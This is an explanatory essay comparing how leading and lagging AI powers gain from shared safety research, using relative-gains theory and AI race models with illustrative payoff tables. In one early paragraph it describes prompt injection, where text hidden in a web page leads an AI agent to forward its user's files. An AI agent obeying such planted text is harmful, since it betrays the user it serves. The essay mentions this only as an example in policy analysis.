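# Whether a Leading or a Lagging AI Power Gains More from Shared Safety Research

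## Leaders, laggards and two ways to count a gain

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Some of it takes place in countries that are competing to build the most capable systems, above all the United States and China. A finding can pass between such rivals through a published paper, a joint test or a deliberate handover. The two sides need not gain equally from it, because the same research can do quite different things for the country with the more capable systems (the leader) and the country that is behind (the laggard).

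There are two common but conflicting intuitions about who gains more. One is that sharing favours the laggard. Its companies may have strong systems that they dare not release because they don't know how to make them safe enough. If they learned the missing technique, they would release the systems and close part of the gap. The other is that sharing favours the leader, which has a great deal to lose if a rival in a hurry builds something dangerous.

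Both can be true of a single finding. Take AI agents, programs that read a user's email, browse the web and make purchases for the user. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides text in a web page telling any agent that reads it to forward the user's files. The agent may comply because it can't reliably tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's. Now suppose researchers in the leading country publish a way of training agents that stops most of these attacks, and developers in the lagging country adopt it. Attackers then hijack fewer agents there, which also prevents some attacks on hospitals and banks in the leading country. But firms in the lagging country that had refused to use agents now start buying them, which gives that country's developers revenue and experience.

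In the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that sharing much of what safety researchers learn is often in every party's interest, at "little to no competitive cost". But they also call worries about the reliability and security of agents a leading bottleneck to adoption, and they count progress on these problems as an aid to innovation as much as a safeguard. Both views are hard to hold about the same research without some qualification. If sharing a technique removes a bottleneck for a rival, the sharer gives up some competitive advantage, and the useful question is how that loss compares with the danger the technique removes.

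### Some terms

Shared safety research here means findings that lower the chance that AI systems cause serious harm and that are available to both powers. Shared harm is damage from one power's AI system that also affects the other power. Models with publicly downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are an obvious source of shared harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that once a developer releases the weights, nobody can recall them and the risks spread across borders.

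The safety-performance tradeoff is the choice between a more capable system and a less dangerous one, at a given level of knowledge. New research improves the available options but doesn't determine how a developer will use the improvement. Some techniques raise safety and performance together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the model both better behaved and a better product.

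Enmity measures how bad a rival's victory is for a power, on a scale where a shared disaster counts as 1. "Victory" means being first to AI strong enough to give a lasting upper hand. At an enmity of 0, a power does not mind who wins. At 0.5, it would consider certain defeat as bad as a coin toss between its own victory and a shared disaster.

### Absolute and relative gains

Political scientists spent much of the 1980s and 1990s arguing about a more general version of the problem. A power's absolute gain is how much better off it becomes, whatever happens to its rival, while its relative gain is how much it gains compared with its rival. Liberal institutionalists, who think international institutions can help self-interested states cooperate, assumed that governments care mainly about absolute gains. Realists replied that states have no higher authority to protect them, so each must worry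 about what others will do with their gains.

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, put the realist case in a form that is easy to calculate with. Let V be a state's own gain from an arrangement and W its partner's gain. The state's utility is then

U = V − k(W − V)

where k is its sensitivity to gaps. Grieco held that k is above zero even between allies. Suppose sharing a finding is worth 5 to the leader and 8 to the laggard. With k = 0.5 the leader's utility is 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, and it shares. With k = 2 it is 5 − 2 × 3 = −1, and the leader keeps the finding to itself, though it would have been 5 better off in absolute terms. Sharing stops paying at k = 5/3, where the two terms cancel. The same condition gives a ceiling on how lopsided a deal can be: the partner's gain must stay below 1 + 1/k times one's own. A state with k = 2 will put up with a partner that gains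 up to one and a half times as much as it does, while a state with k = 0.5 will put up with three times as much.

This formula is milder than Grieco's verbal rule, under which a state declines to join if it believes its partner will gain more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed the mismatch with a gain of 25 for one state and 60 for the other. Under the verbal rule the first state refuses, but with k = 0.7 the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so it joins. Lieshout's other objection, which matters more for AI, is that Grieco compares the partners' gains with each other but not with what happens if there is no deal. A state may hate that its ally gains more from an alliance and still sign if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. A serious AI accident could be a comparable threat. The leader has to compare sharing a finding with a world in which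 the laggard carries on without it, and that world may well be more dangerous than today's.

### Where the sensitivity comes from

The formula does not explain why k should be high or low. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that states worry about gaps because of the constraints they face, so we need not assume that some governments simply prefer being ahead. The relevant constraint here is how much a state would lose by using force. If war would ruin whoever started it, a rival's faster growth is not a threat. If an attacker would lose little, the rival could use its larger gain this year to attack the next, and even a government that cares only about its own welfare will turn down the unequal deal. Keohane and Martin (1995), writing as institutionalists in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, similarly argued that the weight of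 relative gains depends partly on whether military technology favours attack or defence.

So k depends on what a lead in AI makes possible, not on fixed traits of Washington or Beijing. If both capitals keep nuclear forces that would survive a first strike, and no AI system can change that, a modest lead in AI gives little coercive power and k should be fairly low. If a lead of a few months would let one side disable the other's weapons or networks, k would be high, and reasonably so. The second case also undercuts a standard argument that rivals who meet repeatedly learn to cooperate because each can punish the other later. The political scientist Miller (2024) observes in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* that this argument fails once one player can eliminate the other, since there is no next round.

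The number of powers also matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors but matters less when there are more. If two powers care only about the gap between them, any improvement in one's position is a loss for the other, so no deal can please both. If a third power stays outside the deal and gains nothing, the leader's gain of 5 compares with gains of 8 and 0 for its rivals, an average of 4. The leader has then improved its position relative to its rivals' average, even though it has lost ground to its partner. Sharing is therefore hardest when the United States and China are the only powers that count, and gets easier to the extent that either also worries about falling behind another country.

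Snidal argued that relative gains seriously damage cooperation if the underlying situation is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The damage is much smaller if the absolute gains don't have that structure, a condition that summaries often omit. Sharing safety research may well not be a prisoner's dilemma, because a leader can want its rival to have a finding even if the rival sends nothing back. Bucknall and colleagues list unilateral sharing by a leader, in its own interest, among the ordinary reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technology.

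In a later exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons states might be sensitive to gaps in gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that the effect of the number of states does not depend on the disputed assumptions. All three agree that relative gains can obstruct cooperation between two powers, so the dispute matters less for a two-power race.

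### What is different about safety

Most of this debate concerned trade, territory and arms. Miller holds that all gains are relative for goods worth fighting over, because two states are in effect dividing a dollar and a better deal for one is a worse deal for the other. That describes a border or a market reasonably well, but it fits a lower chance of an AI-enabled pandemic poorly. Neither state can get more of that safety by leaving the other with less, and if the laggard's laboratories become less likely to cause a pandemic, the leader's population is safer too.

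In Grieco's terms, the rival's improvement is part of one's own gain, so V and W are not separate numbers. Suppose that a fraction s of whatever the rival gains comes back to the leader as reduced danger, and that the leader gets v from the arrangement directly. Then V = v + sW. Putting this into the formula and collecting terms gives

U = (1 + k)v + W[(1 + k)s − k]

and a larger gain for the rival makes the leader better off whenever s is greater than k/(1 + k). For k = 0.5 the threshold is one third, and for k = 2 it is two thirds. The earlier example fits if v = 1 and s = 0.5, since 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5. Let the laggard's gain now rise from 8 to 12. The leader's own gain rises to 7. At k = 0.5 its utility goes up from 3.5 to 4.5, so it is pleased that the laggard did better. At k = 2 its utility falls from −1 to −3.

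The size of s varies by finding. A method that stops a model from helping with a biological weapon has a high s, because pathogens cross borders. A method that stops a customer-service agent from promising refunds has an s of nearly zero, because almost all of the benefit stays with the company that uses it. A leader that worries about gaps has no security reason to share that second method.

### The tests for sharing

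With only two powers and one race, it is possible to drop k and write down directly what each side is afraid of. Let there be three outcomes: the leader wins, the laggard wins, or there is a disaster that falls on both. The leader should share if

(fall in the chance of shared disaster) × (cost of disaster) > (rise in the rival's chance of winning) × (value of winning)

where the value of winning is the difference, for the leader, between its own victory and its rival's. If the cost of disaster is set at 1, the value of winning is simply the leader's enmity, e, and the test becomes Δd > e × Δr, with Δd for the fall in the chance of disaster and Δr for the rise in the rival's chance of winning.

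The laggard's test is the same with the roles reversed. The laggard should want research shared, including its own, if the fall in the chance of disaster times the harm from disaster exceeds the rise in the *leader's* chance of winning times what winning is worth to the laggard. The laggard passes automatically if the finding speeds it up, but not, as people often assume, just because it is receiving help. Both sides can use shared research, and if the leader had stronger systems waiting for a safety fix, the leader is the one that accelerates. The invented figures below show both possibilities.

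| Outcome | No sharing | Sharing mainly speeds up the laggard | Sharing mainly speeds up the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader wins | 55% | 51% | 63% |
| Laggard wins | 25% | 35% | 23% |
| Shared disaster | 20% | 14% | 14% |

In the middle column, the chance of disaster falls by 6 points and the laggard's chance of winning rises by 10, so the leader should share if its enmity is below 0.6. The laggard benefits from both changes and accepts at any level of enmity. In the last column, the leader benefits from both a lower chance of disaster and an 8-point rise in its chance of winning. The laggard should accept only if its enmity is below 0.75.

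In the middle column, 6 of the laggard's extra 10 points come from averted disasters and 4 come from the leader. If all 10 had come from averted disasters, the leader would have kept its 55%, and sharing would have benefited it at any enmity below 1. So even when sharing improves the laggard's chances, a leader that thinks a disaster worse than defeat has reason to withhold a finding only if sharing also reduces its own chance of winning.

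The test also shows that k was standing in for the leader's fear of what it would suffer if the laggard won. In the middle column, with an enmity of 0.3 on each side, the leader's expected loss falls from 0.275 to 0.245 and the laggard's from 0.365 to 0.293. Both gain in absolute terms, and the laggard gains more than twice as much. Using Grieco's formula to reduce the leader's gain because the laggard gained more would count that fear twice, since enmity already includes it.

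The hard part is estimating the two changes in probability. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two risks that affect different sides of the inequality. One is that joint safety work advances AI capabilities everywhere. This would make the fall in the chance of disaster smaller, as would any tendency of developers to use safety gains to move faster. The other is that the work helps a rival catch up, which increases the rival's chance of winning. They judge that both risks depend heavily on the research topic. A method for verifying how much computing power a training run used probably does nothing for anyone's capabilities, but general-purpose software for safety experiments could, with little change, also help a developer build stronger systems.

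## One-shot race models: when a safety finding becomes speed

Race models connect how far a safety finding lowers the chance of disaster with how far it helps a rival win, but they don't estimate either amount for a particular finding. A laggard that uses a finding only to make its systems safer reduces the danger without gaining ground, while one that uses it only to deploy stronger systems gains ground and leaves the danger unchanged. A model has to explain why a power would do one or the other, and different explanations lead to different advice about whom to help.

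In the simplest models, which are one-shot, each side decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and then one of them wins. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a later model of firms that share a risk of disaster, points out that static race models leave out what rivals can observe about each other and how they coordinate over time. These omissions are a real limitation, but they keep the models simple enough to see which assumption produces which result.

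### Safety or performance

The safety-performance tradeoff model comes from a 2022 working paper by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that worked with Trager to turn the model into an interactive tool, explains it in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. The explanation starts with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems act according to human values and tell every relevant company and government, yet a few years later the systems in use are just as risky as before.

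Stronger systems are harder to make safe, so the highest level of safety that current knowledge allows falls as performance rises. A safety finding raises that level at every level of performance. A developer can then keep its system as it is and run less risk, or accept the same risk as before and deploy a stronger system. Economists use the term risk compensation when people take more risk because an activity has become safer. With seatbelts and bicycle helmets, this usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. In a race it can cancel all of it, because a developer that keeps the gain as safety falls behind one that uses it to deploy a stronger system.

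A power can't turn a safety finding into performance once it reaches its capability ceiling, the strongest system it could build if it ignored safety. At that point the finding only lowers risk. Below the ceiling, a power's safety constraint binds if it would deploy stronger systems once it knew how to make them safe enough. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, since those companies are already at the ceiling.

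A simple model shows why a power might keep its risk constant as its safety knowledge grows. Let r be the risk of disaster it accepts, K its safety knowledge, and K × r its system's performance. Suppose the payoff from success equals performance and the payoff from disaster is zero. The power then maximises (1 − r) × K × r. The best r is 50% whatever the value of K, because K multiplies the whole expression. If the payoff from success grows only with the square root of performance, the best r is one third, again whatever the value of K. In both cases, doubling K doubles performance without changing the risk.

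If the power already has something worth b that a disaster would destroy, it maximises (1 − r)(Kr + b), and its best choice is r = ½ − b/(2K). With b = 1, a power with K = 1 deploys nothing. At K = 2 it accepts a 25% risk, and at K = 4 it accepts 37.5%. Better safety knowledge increases the danger here because it makes it worthwhile to deploy a technology that was previously too risky.

It is unclear how often this happens. Modeling Cooperation thinks total risk could rise in the competitive model but is highly unlikely to in practice, because that requires a finding that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study races over time and conclude that risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. Faster safety progress can also slow a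 race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can respond to each other. They find that racing is the only equilibrium when disaster risk, the speed of safety progress and current payoffs are low, and that only a slower pace is an equilibrium when they are high.

All of this assumes that a developer weighs safety against performance in a fairly orderly way. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats this as a good description of reasonable but rushed developers, but a poor description of situations where political feasibility determines whether a precaution is taken.

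### Five cases

The figures below are invented, and the rule behind them is much cruder than the model of Trager and his co-authors. A power's performance equals the risk it tolerates, in percentage points, times its safety knowledge, up to its ceiling. Its actual risk is therefore its performance divided by its knowledge. Every power tolerates 5% except the reckless laggard, which always performs at its ceiling. The leader has knowledge of 2, a performance of 10 and a ceiling of 10, except in the last case, where its ceiling is 12.

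| Case | Laggard's ceiling | Laggard's knowledge | Laggard's performance | Laggard's risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Held-back laggard receives the leader's knowledge | 8 | 1 → 2 | 5 → 8 | 5% → 4% | 5 → 2 |
| (b) Reckless laggard receives it | 8 | 1 → 2 | 8 → 8 | 8% → 4% | 2 → 2 |
| (c) Distant laggard receives it | 3 | 1 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 3% → 1.5% | 7 → 7 |
| (d) Laggard already has it | 8 | 2 → 2 | 8 → 8 | 4% → 4% | 2 → 2 |
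| (e) Joint finding, leader held back | 8 | 2 → 2.4 | 8 → 8 | 4% → 3.3% | 2 → 4 |

Only the held-back laggard catches up. With knowledge of 2, it could run at 10 within its risk tolerance, but its ceiling is 8, so the unused margin lowers its risk by 1 point. The reckless laggard's risk falls by 4 points, and the leader loses nothing. In the joint case, the leader's performance rises from 10 to 12 while its risk stays at 5%, so its entire benefit is speed, while the laggard's is safety. Which side's safety constraint binds today is an empirical question.

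The size of the finding matters too. Suppose the leader passes on only half of what it knows, raising the held-back laggard's knowledge from 1 to 1.5. The laggard's performance rises to 7.5 but its risk stays at 5%, so the leader has lost half of its lead without any gain in safety. Further help lowers the laggard's risk only once its knowledge passes 1.6, where it reaches its ceiling. Modeling Cooperation finds the same pattern in the full model, where small insights may leave total safety unchanged until developers hit the ceiling. A leader that has decided to help a held-back rival should therefore help a lot, because a half-measure gives up almost as much of the lead without reducing risk.

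The leader can also choose what to share. In Modeling Cooperation's tool, findings that don't scale with performance reduce risk. In the illustration, suppose a technique raises the held-back laggard's knowledge to 2 for systems up to a performance of 5 and does nothing for stronger ones. The laggard's risk falls from 5% to 2.5%. Moving up to 6 would mean a risk of 6%, above its tolerance, so it stays at 5 and the gap doesn't change. The leader therefore does much better to share fixes for systems its rival already runs than fixes for systems the rival hopes to run next.

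Warnings are better still. A laggard with knowledge of 1 that believes it has 1.5 runs at a performance of 7.5 and thinks its risk is 5%, when it is really 7.5%. If the leader shows it convincing evidence that the laggard's safeguards fail, the laggard cuts its performance to 5, which lowers its risk to 5% and widens the leader's margin from 2.5 to 5. But a false warning would slow the laggard just as well, so the laggard has good reason to distrust one that it can't check for itself.

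The reckless laggard may not be the ideal recipient it appears to be, for two reasons. First, it has to adopt the finding, and the illustration assumes that adoption requires no sacrifice. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that financial incentives may lead reckless developers to reject even convincing safety research. Second, a finding may also raise the ceiling, a possibility that Modeling Cooperation says its model leaves out. If the shared technique raises the reckless laggard's ceiling from 8 to 9, its risk falls only to 4.5% and the gap narrows from 2 to 1.

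### When only the winner can cause a disaster

The illustration also holds tolerance for risk fixed, though a power with a rival close behind will presumably accept more risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how much more. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so more safety means less speed, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival does, where e is enmity, and 0 in a disaster.

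Suppose both sides know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake by choosing just under s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. Staying behind gives it (1 − e)s. The leader is secure as long as overtaking isn't worth it, and the two payoffs are equal at

s = Δ/e

which is the highest safety the leader can afford. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 it chooses a safety of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 would bring the chance down to 20%, and a lead of 0.5 or more would remove it. So in this model a large lead is what makes safety affordable, and anything that narrows it is dangerous even if the laggard never wins.

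The model has no variable for safety knowledge, but one is easy to add. Let safety cost each side a × s instead of s, with a = 1 for a side that lacks the finding and a smaller a for a side that has it. The same reasoning gives a leader's safety of

s = Δ / (a<sub>leader</sub> − (1 − e) × a<sub>laggard</sub>)

up to a maximum of 1. Take a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a finding that makes safety a quarter cheaper.

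| Who has the finding | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Laggard only | 0.32 | 68% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.53 | 47% | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Leader only | 0.80 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

A safety finding that both sides have is better than no finding. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) build on the same model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and note that when capabilities vary more widely, firms need to sacrifice a smaller part of their score to be safe. Reducing the speed that every firm gives up for safety has the same effect, and Armstrong and colleagues show that this always lowers the risk.

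Both sides do best when only the leader has the finding. If the laggard has it too, overtaking becomes more attractive because the laggard can do it less recklessly. The leader responds by cutting its own safety from 0.80 to 0.53. This leaves even the laggard worse off, since it loses the race either way and now faces a more dangerous winner. With these numbers, a laggard that makes a safety discovery should hand it to the leader, which raises the laggard's payoff from 0.16 to 0.27.

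Two assumptions produce this lopsided result. The first is that the side with the better score always wins, so the laggard's speed matters only as a threat. The second is that a laggard that loses harms nobody, so making its systems safer has no value in itself. In the reckless laggard's case, by contrast, the leader benefited only because the laggard's systems became safer.

### Luck and dangerous losers

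Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed both assumptions. They let chance play a part through a parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. With two powers,

chance that the leader wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × gap))

At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. The paper's historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort seemed to offer little advantage, and American, German and Soviet scientists kept publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast roughly when a bomb would be ready, and spending rose sharply.

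Decisiveness changes the terms of sharing a good deal. For the held-back laggard of the illustration, the gap closes from 5 to 2. If m = 0.2, the leader's chance of finishing first falls from 73% to 60%. If m = 0.02, it falls only from 52.5% to 51%. The earlier test, Δd > e × Δr, then gives the highest enmity at which sharing pays:

| | Only the winner can cause a disaster | Either side can cause one |
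|---|---|---|
| Decisive race (m = 0.2) | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Race with much luck (m = 0.02) | 0.26 | 0.52 |

In the top left corner, the leader should help only if it thinks the laggard's victory would be less than a thirtieth as bad as a disaster, and rivals are unlikely to think that. In the bottom right corner, it should help even if it thinks defeat would be half as bad as a disaster. The finding and the laggard are the same in both cells. With the reckless laggard, the leader gains from sharing in all four cells at any enmity below 1, because the gap stays the same. These thresholds assume that each side's tolerance stays at 5%. If a narrower gap makes the leader less careful, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the thresholds are too high.

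In the model itself, both sides choose their safety, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. To study losers that cause disasters, they make overall safety a weighted sum: a fraction γ of the winner's safety plus 1 − γ of the loser's, with γ between 0.5 and 1. One might expect everybody to be more careful when everybody's care counts. The opposite happens. When neither side knows its own capability, each side's safety is multiplied by

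γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)

so long as it is below the maximum. At γ = 1 the multiplier is 1. At γ = 0.5 with an enmity of 0.9 it is 0.55, so safety falls by almost half, while with an enmity of 0.2 it is 0.9. Part of the benefit of a power's care now arrives in the cases where its rival wins, and a power that hates losing puts little value on making those cases safe. This is the usual trouble with public goods such as clean air, where each contributor gets only part of the benefit and so does too little.

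A second effect appears when each side knows its own capability but not the other's. The weakest sides become more careful, because their safety matters even if they lose. Moderately strong sides become the riskiest and are also more likely to win. In the paper's simulations, the danger on balance rises steadily as the loser's share grows.

In their summary of the paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues tentatively conclude that if the losers of a race can cause disasters, policymakers should shift their attention from low-capability to high-capability actors and give the latter reasons not to shirk on safety, "for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader". The idea is that weak actors have already become more careful, while strong ones are tempted to leave safety to others, and shared knowledge makes safety easier to achieve.

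The suggestion has some support elsewhere. The extended version of Armstrong and colleagues' model also favours giving a finding to the leader, and Modeling Cooperation lists "boosting only the leader's safety" among the ways research can reduce risk. But the suggestion has not been proved in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, which has no variable for knowledge that passes between the sides. Their article also gives a reason to help the laggard. When capabilities are public, the eventual loser is likely to be the weaker side and to invest less in safety, so its systems add more to the danger as its share grows. A leader with a binding constraint may also turn the knowledge into speed, as in the joint-finding case. Modeling Cooperation adds that boosting the laggard can reduce risk when the leader is already at its ceiling.

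Sharing safety research also tells each side something about the other's progress, since a paper on controlling a certain kind of agent suggests that whoever wrote it has such an agent. Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge can be harmful. In their model, with two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any capability, 33% if each team knows its own and 42% if each knows both, because two teams that discover they are close will cut corners to win. In simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness, m, is above about 6, with capabilities running from 0 to 1.44. Below that, openness mainly stops powers from racing in the mistaken belief that they are behind.

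### Helping the more cautious side

So far the two sides have differed in capability and knowledge. They may also differ in how seriously they take the danger, and it seems natural to help whichever side takes it more seriously. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, tested this intuition for a different sort of help, cheaper computing power. Each player buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

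performance: p = B × X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>

safety: s = A × X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> × p<sup>−θ</sup>

X<sub>p</sub> and X<sub>s</sub> are the amounts spent on performance and safety. A and B measure how productive the spending is, α and β measure how well it scales, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A player's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

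In this model, a player is safety-conscious if it believes A is low, meaning it thinks safety is hard to achieve. Helping this player is better for overall safety than helping its competitor, provided that the two disagree widely and only the winner can cause a disaster. A player that thinks safety is trivially easy will spend a subsidy on performance. If the disagreement is moderate, helping the more cautious player can be the worse choice. If each player can independently cause a disaster, the result no longer holds in general, even for wide disagreements, because the careless player can do harm without winning.

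Caution can also mean that a player would suffer more from a disaster. It is then often better to help the less cautious player. Helping the cautious player makes its rival cut corners to keep up, and the cautious player may be unable to make up for that with its own spending. Helping the less cautious player relieves the pressure on it, and the cautious player won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up as its rival would. So helping the more cautious side is poor advice until one knows whether that side is cautious because it thinks the problem is hard or because it has more to lose.

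Jensen and colleagues reach a related result for players that differ in skill. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the player that is better at producing performance is safer than subsidising its rival whenever θ is above −1, which covers almost any realistic tradeoff. If both can cause disasters, this holds only when θ is fairly high. In their model, a large enough subsidy to a single player always makes the race safe, because competitors can no longer keep up and the subsidised player is free to be careful. That conclusion depends on a prize of fixed size, and they acknowledge that it fails if players also value better performance for its own sake.

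Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically at many test points and did not prove these claims, so they describe them as robust observations about the model's behaviour. A more serious limitation here is that the claims concern computing power rather than safety knowledge. A laggard can use cheaper computing power directly to improve performance. It can do something similar with a safety finding if its safety constraint binds, and then the results carry over at least roughly. They don't carry over for a power at its capability ceiling, because the finding can only make its systems safer. Jensen and colleagues leave the sharing of useful insights between competitors for later research.

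### When sharing leaves the odds unchanged

The most optimistic argument for sharing comes from the study of science. Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, asked why scientists share results when only the first to make a discovery gets the credit. He gives each research programme a probability of making the discovery at each moment and compares their chances of being first, assuming both would eventually succeed. He proves that sharing leaves these chances unchanged if it speeds up the programmes equally. Everyone then gains from faster discovery and nobody becomes less likely to be first, so all of them could agree in advance to share everything.

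If the leader and the laggard make discoveries at constant rates of 0.3 and 0.1 a year, the leader comes first with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. If sharing doubles both rates, the factor of 2 cancels and the leader's chance stays the same. But if sharing doubles only the laggard's rate, the leader's chance falls to 60%, which gives it a reason not to share.

When a safety constraint is binding, a safety finding speeds up the side that was waiting for it. If only one side was waiting, the odds of winning the race change. If safety findings made nobody faster, they would satisfy the condition almost automatically, and rivals could agree to share all safety research while each kept its capability research secret.

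A safety finding that helps both powers equally can still change their chances of winning. Suppose safety constraints limit both powers' performance, both are well below their ceilings, and a joint finding doubles everyone's safety knowledge. The leader's performance rises from 10 to 20 and the laggard's from 5 to 10. Jensen and colleagues set each power's chance of winning equal to its share of total performance, so the leader's chance stays at two thirds. Emery-Xu and colleagues' rule uses the difference in performance, which has doubled, so with m = 0.2 the leader's chance rises from 73% to 88%. Whether the laggard should welcome the finding therefore depends on whether the ratio or the difference in performance matters in AI races, which nobody has settled.

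Strevens's theorem also addresses only who wins the race. In science, earlier discovery is good for everyone, but in a race with a shared risk of disaster, it may leave less time to learn how to make systems safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three competing AI companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research, and finds that complete openness about capabilities would slow them down. If every company publishes its capability findings at once, none can get ahead, so there is no prize for hurrying, and each company's research still adds to the danger from the frontier they all share. Strevens's model assumes that competitors work equally hard whether or not they share, whereas Gan's companies can decide that racing is no longer worthwhile.

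Gan's result holds only if companies publish everything immediately, which real companies don't come close to doing, and he notes that published findings would also reach foreign rivals. The result doesn't apply when companies share safety research but keep capability findings secret, because each could still get ahead by going faster. His illustrative figures suggest how much this incentive to race matters. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6% if the companies keep racing. A common limit on the share used for capability research lowers it to 4.1%.

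## Races over time: the size of the lead and the temptation to gamble

In a one-shot model, neither side can put off its decision. A real power can keep a dangerous system in the laboratory until it knows how to deploy it safely, and how long it waits depends on what it expects its rival to do in the meantime. Waiting is easier for a leader, which may well win anyway, than for a laggard, which will probably lose. A safety finding can therefore lead a power to end its wait and deploy, an effect that one-shot models leave out.

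### A race with the option to wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft from November 2022, models this choice. Each of two powers has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology, and in every period a power below the top level has a fixed chance, α, of moving up one level. Each power can see the other's level. A power at level 1 can deploy only a basic system, which is at the limit of its knowledge. A power at level 2 can deploy an advanced system, which is at the limit of its knowledge, or the basic one, which it understands better. A power at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. Either power can also wait.

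A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both powers, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race goes on. More capable systems are more likely to win, and systems at the limit of a power's knowledge are more likely to cause a disaster. These are the chances in the paper's main illustration if the risk at the limit is 20%:

| Deployment | Wins | Disaster | Harmless failure |
|---|---|---|---|
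| Basic system, power at level 1 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Basic system, power at level 2 | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Advanced system, power at level 2 | 75% | 20% | 5% |

If both powers deploy in the same period, the more capable system goes first, and the other affects the outcome only if the first fails harmlessly. Winning has a payoff of 0, losing has a payoff of −e (where e is the enmity, which is below 1), and a disaster has a payoff of −1. When several patterns of behaviour are stable, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe report the one with the lowest chance of disaster, so their results describe powers that manage to coordinate on the safest stable pattern.

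The draft is preliminary, and no journal version seems to have followed. Fudenberg and Koh still cited it as a working paper in September 2026.

### Safer systems, more disasters

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe consider a race in which enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and the chance of moving up a level is 25% in each period. They vary only the risk of deploying at the limit of one's knowledge. When that risk is above about 20%, both powers wait, and if the laggard draws level they deploy only the basic system. Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the basic system at once while the laggard still waits, and both would deploy the advanced system if they drew level. Below about 17%, each power immediately deploys the most capable system it can.

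The paper charts the total chance of disaster but doesn't say who wins. Its settings are enough to work out both:

| Risk at the limit of knowledge | Leader wins | Laggard wins | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76.7% | 19.6% | 3.7% |
| 19% | 85.2% | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| 16% | 81.0% | 1.9% | 17.1% |
| 10% | 87.1% | 2.2% | 10.7% |
| 6% | 91.1% | 2.5% | 6.4% |

A finding that cuts the risk of such a deployment from 25% to 10% almost triples the chance that the race ends in disaster. Even a cut to 6% leaves that chance higher than before. Each deployment is much safer, but the powers now deploy where they used to wait. This is an extreme form of risk compensation because the powers are choosing whether to deploy at all, rather than between slightly stronger and slightly weaker systems.

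The table also shows that both sides are worse off if the finding cuts the risk from 25% to 10%. The leader's expected loss rises from 0.096 to 0.114, and the laggard's rises far more, from 0.268 to 0.368. If the finding cuts the risk to 6% instead, the leader benefits because its expected loss falls to 0.072, but the laggard's is 0.338, still higher than without the finding.

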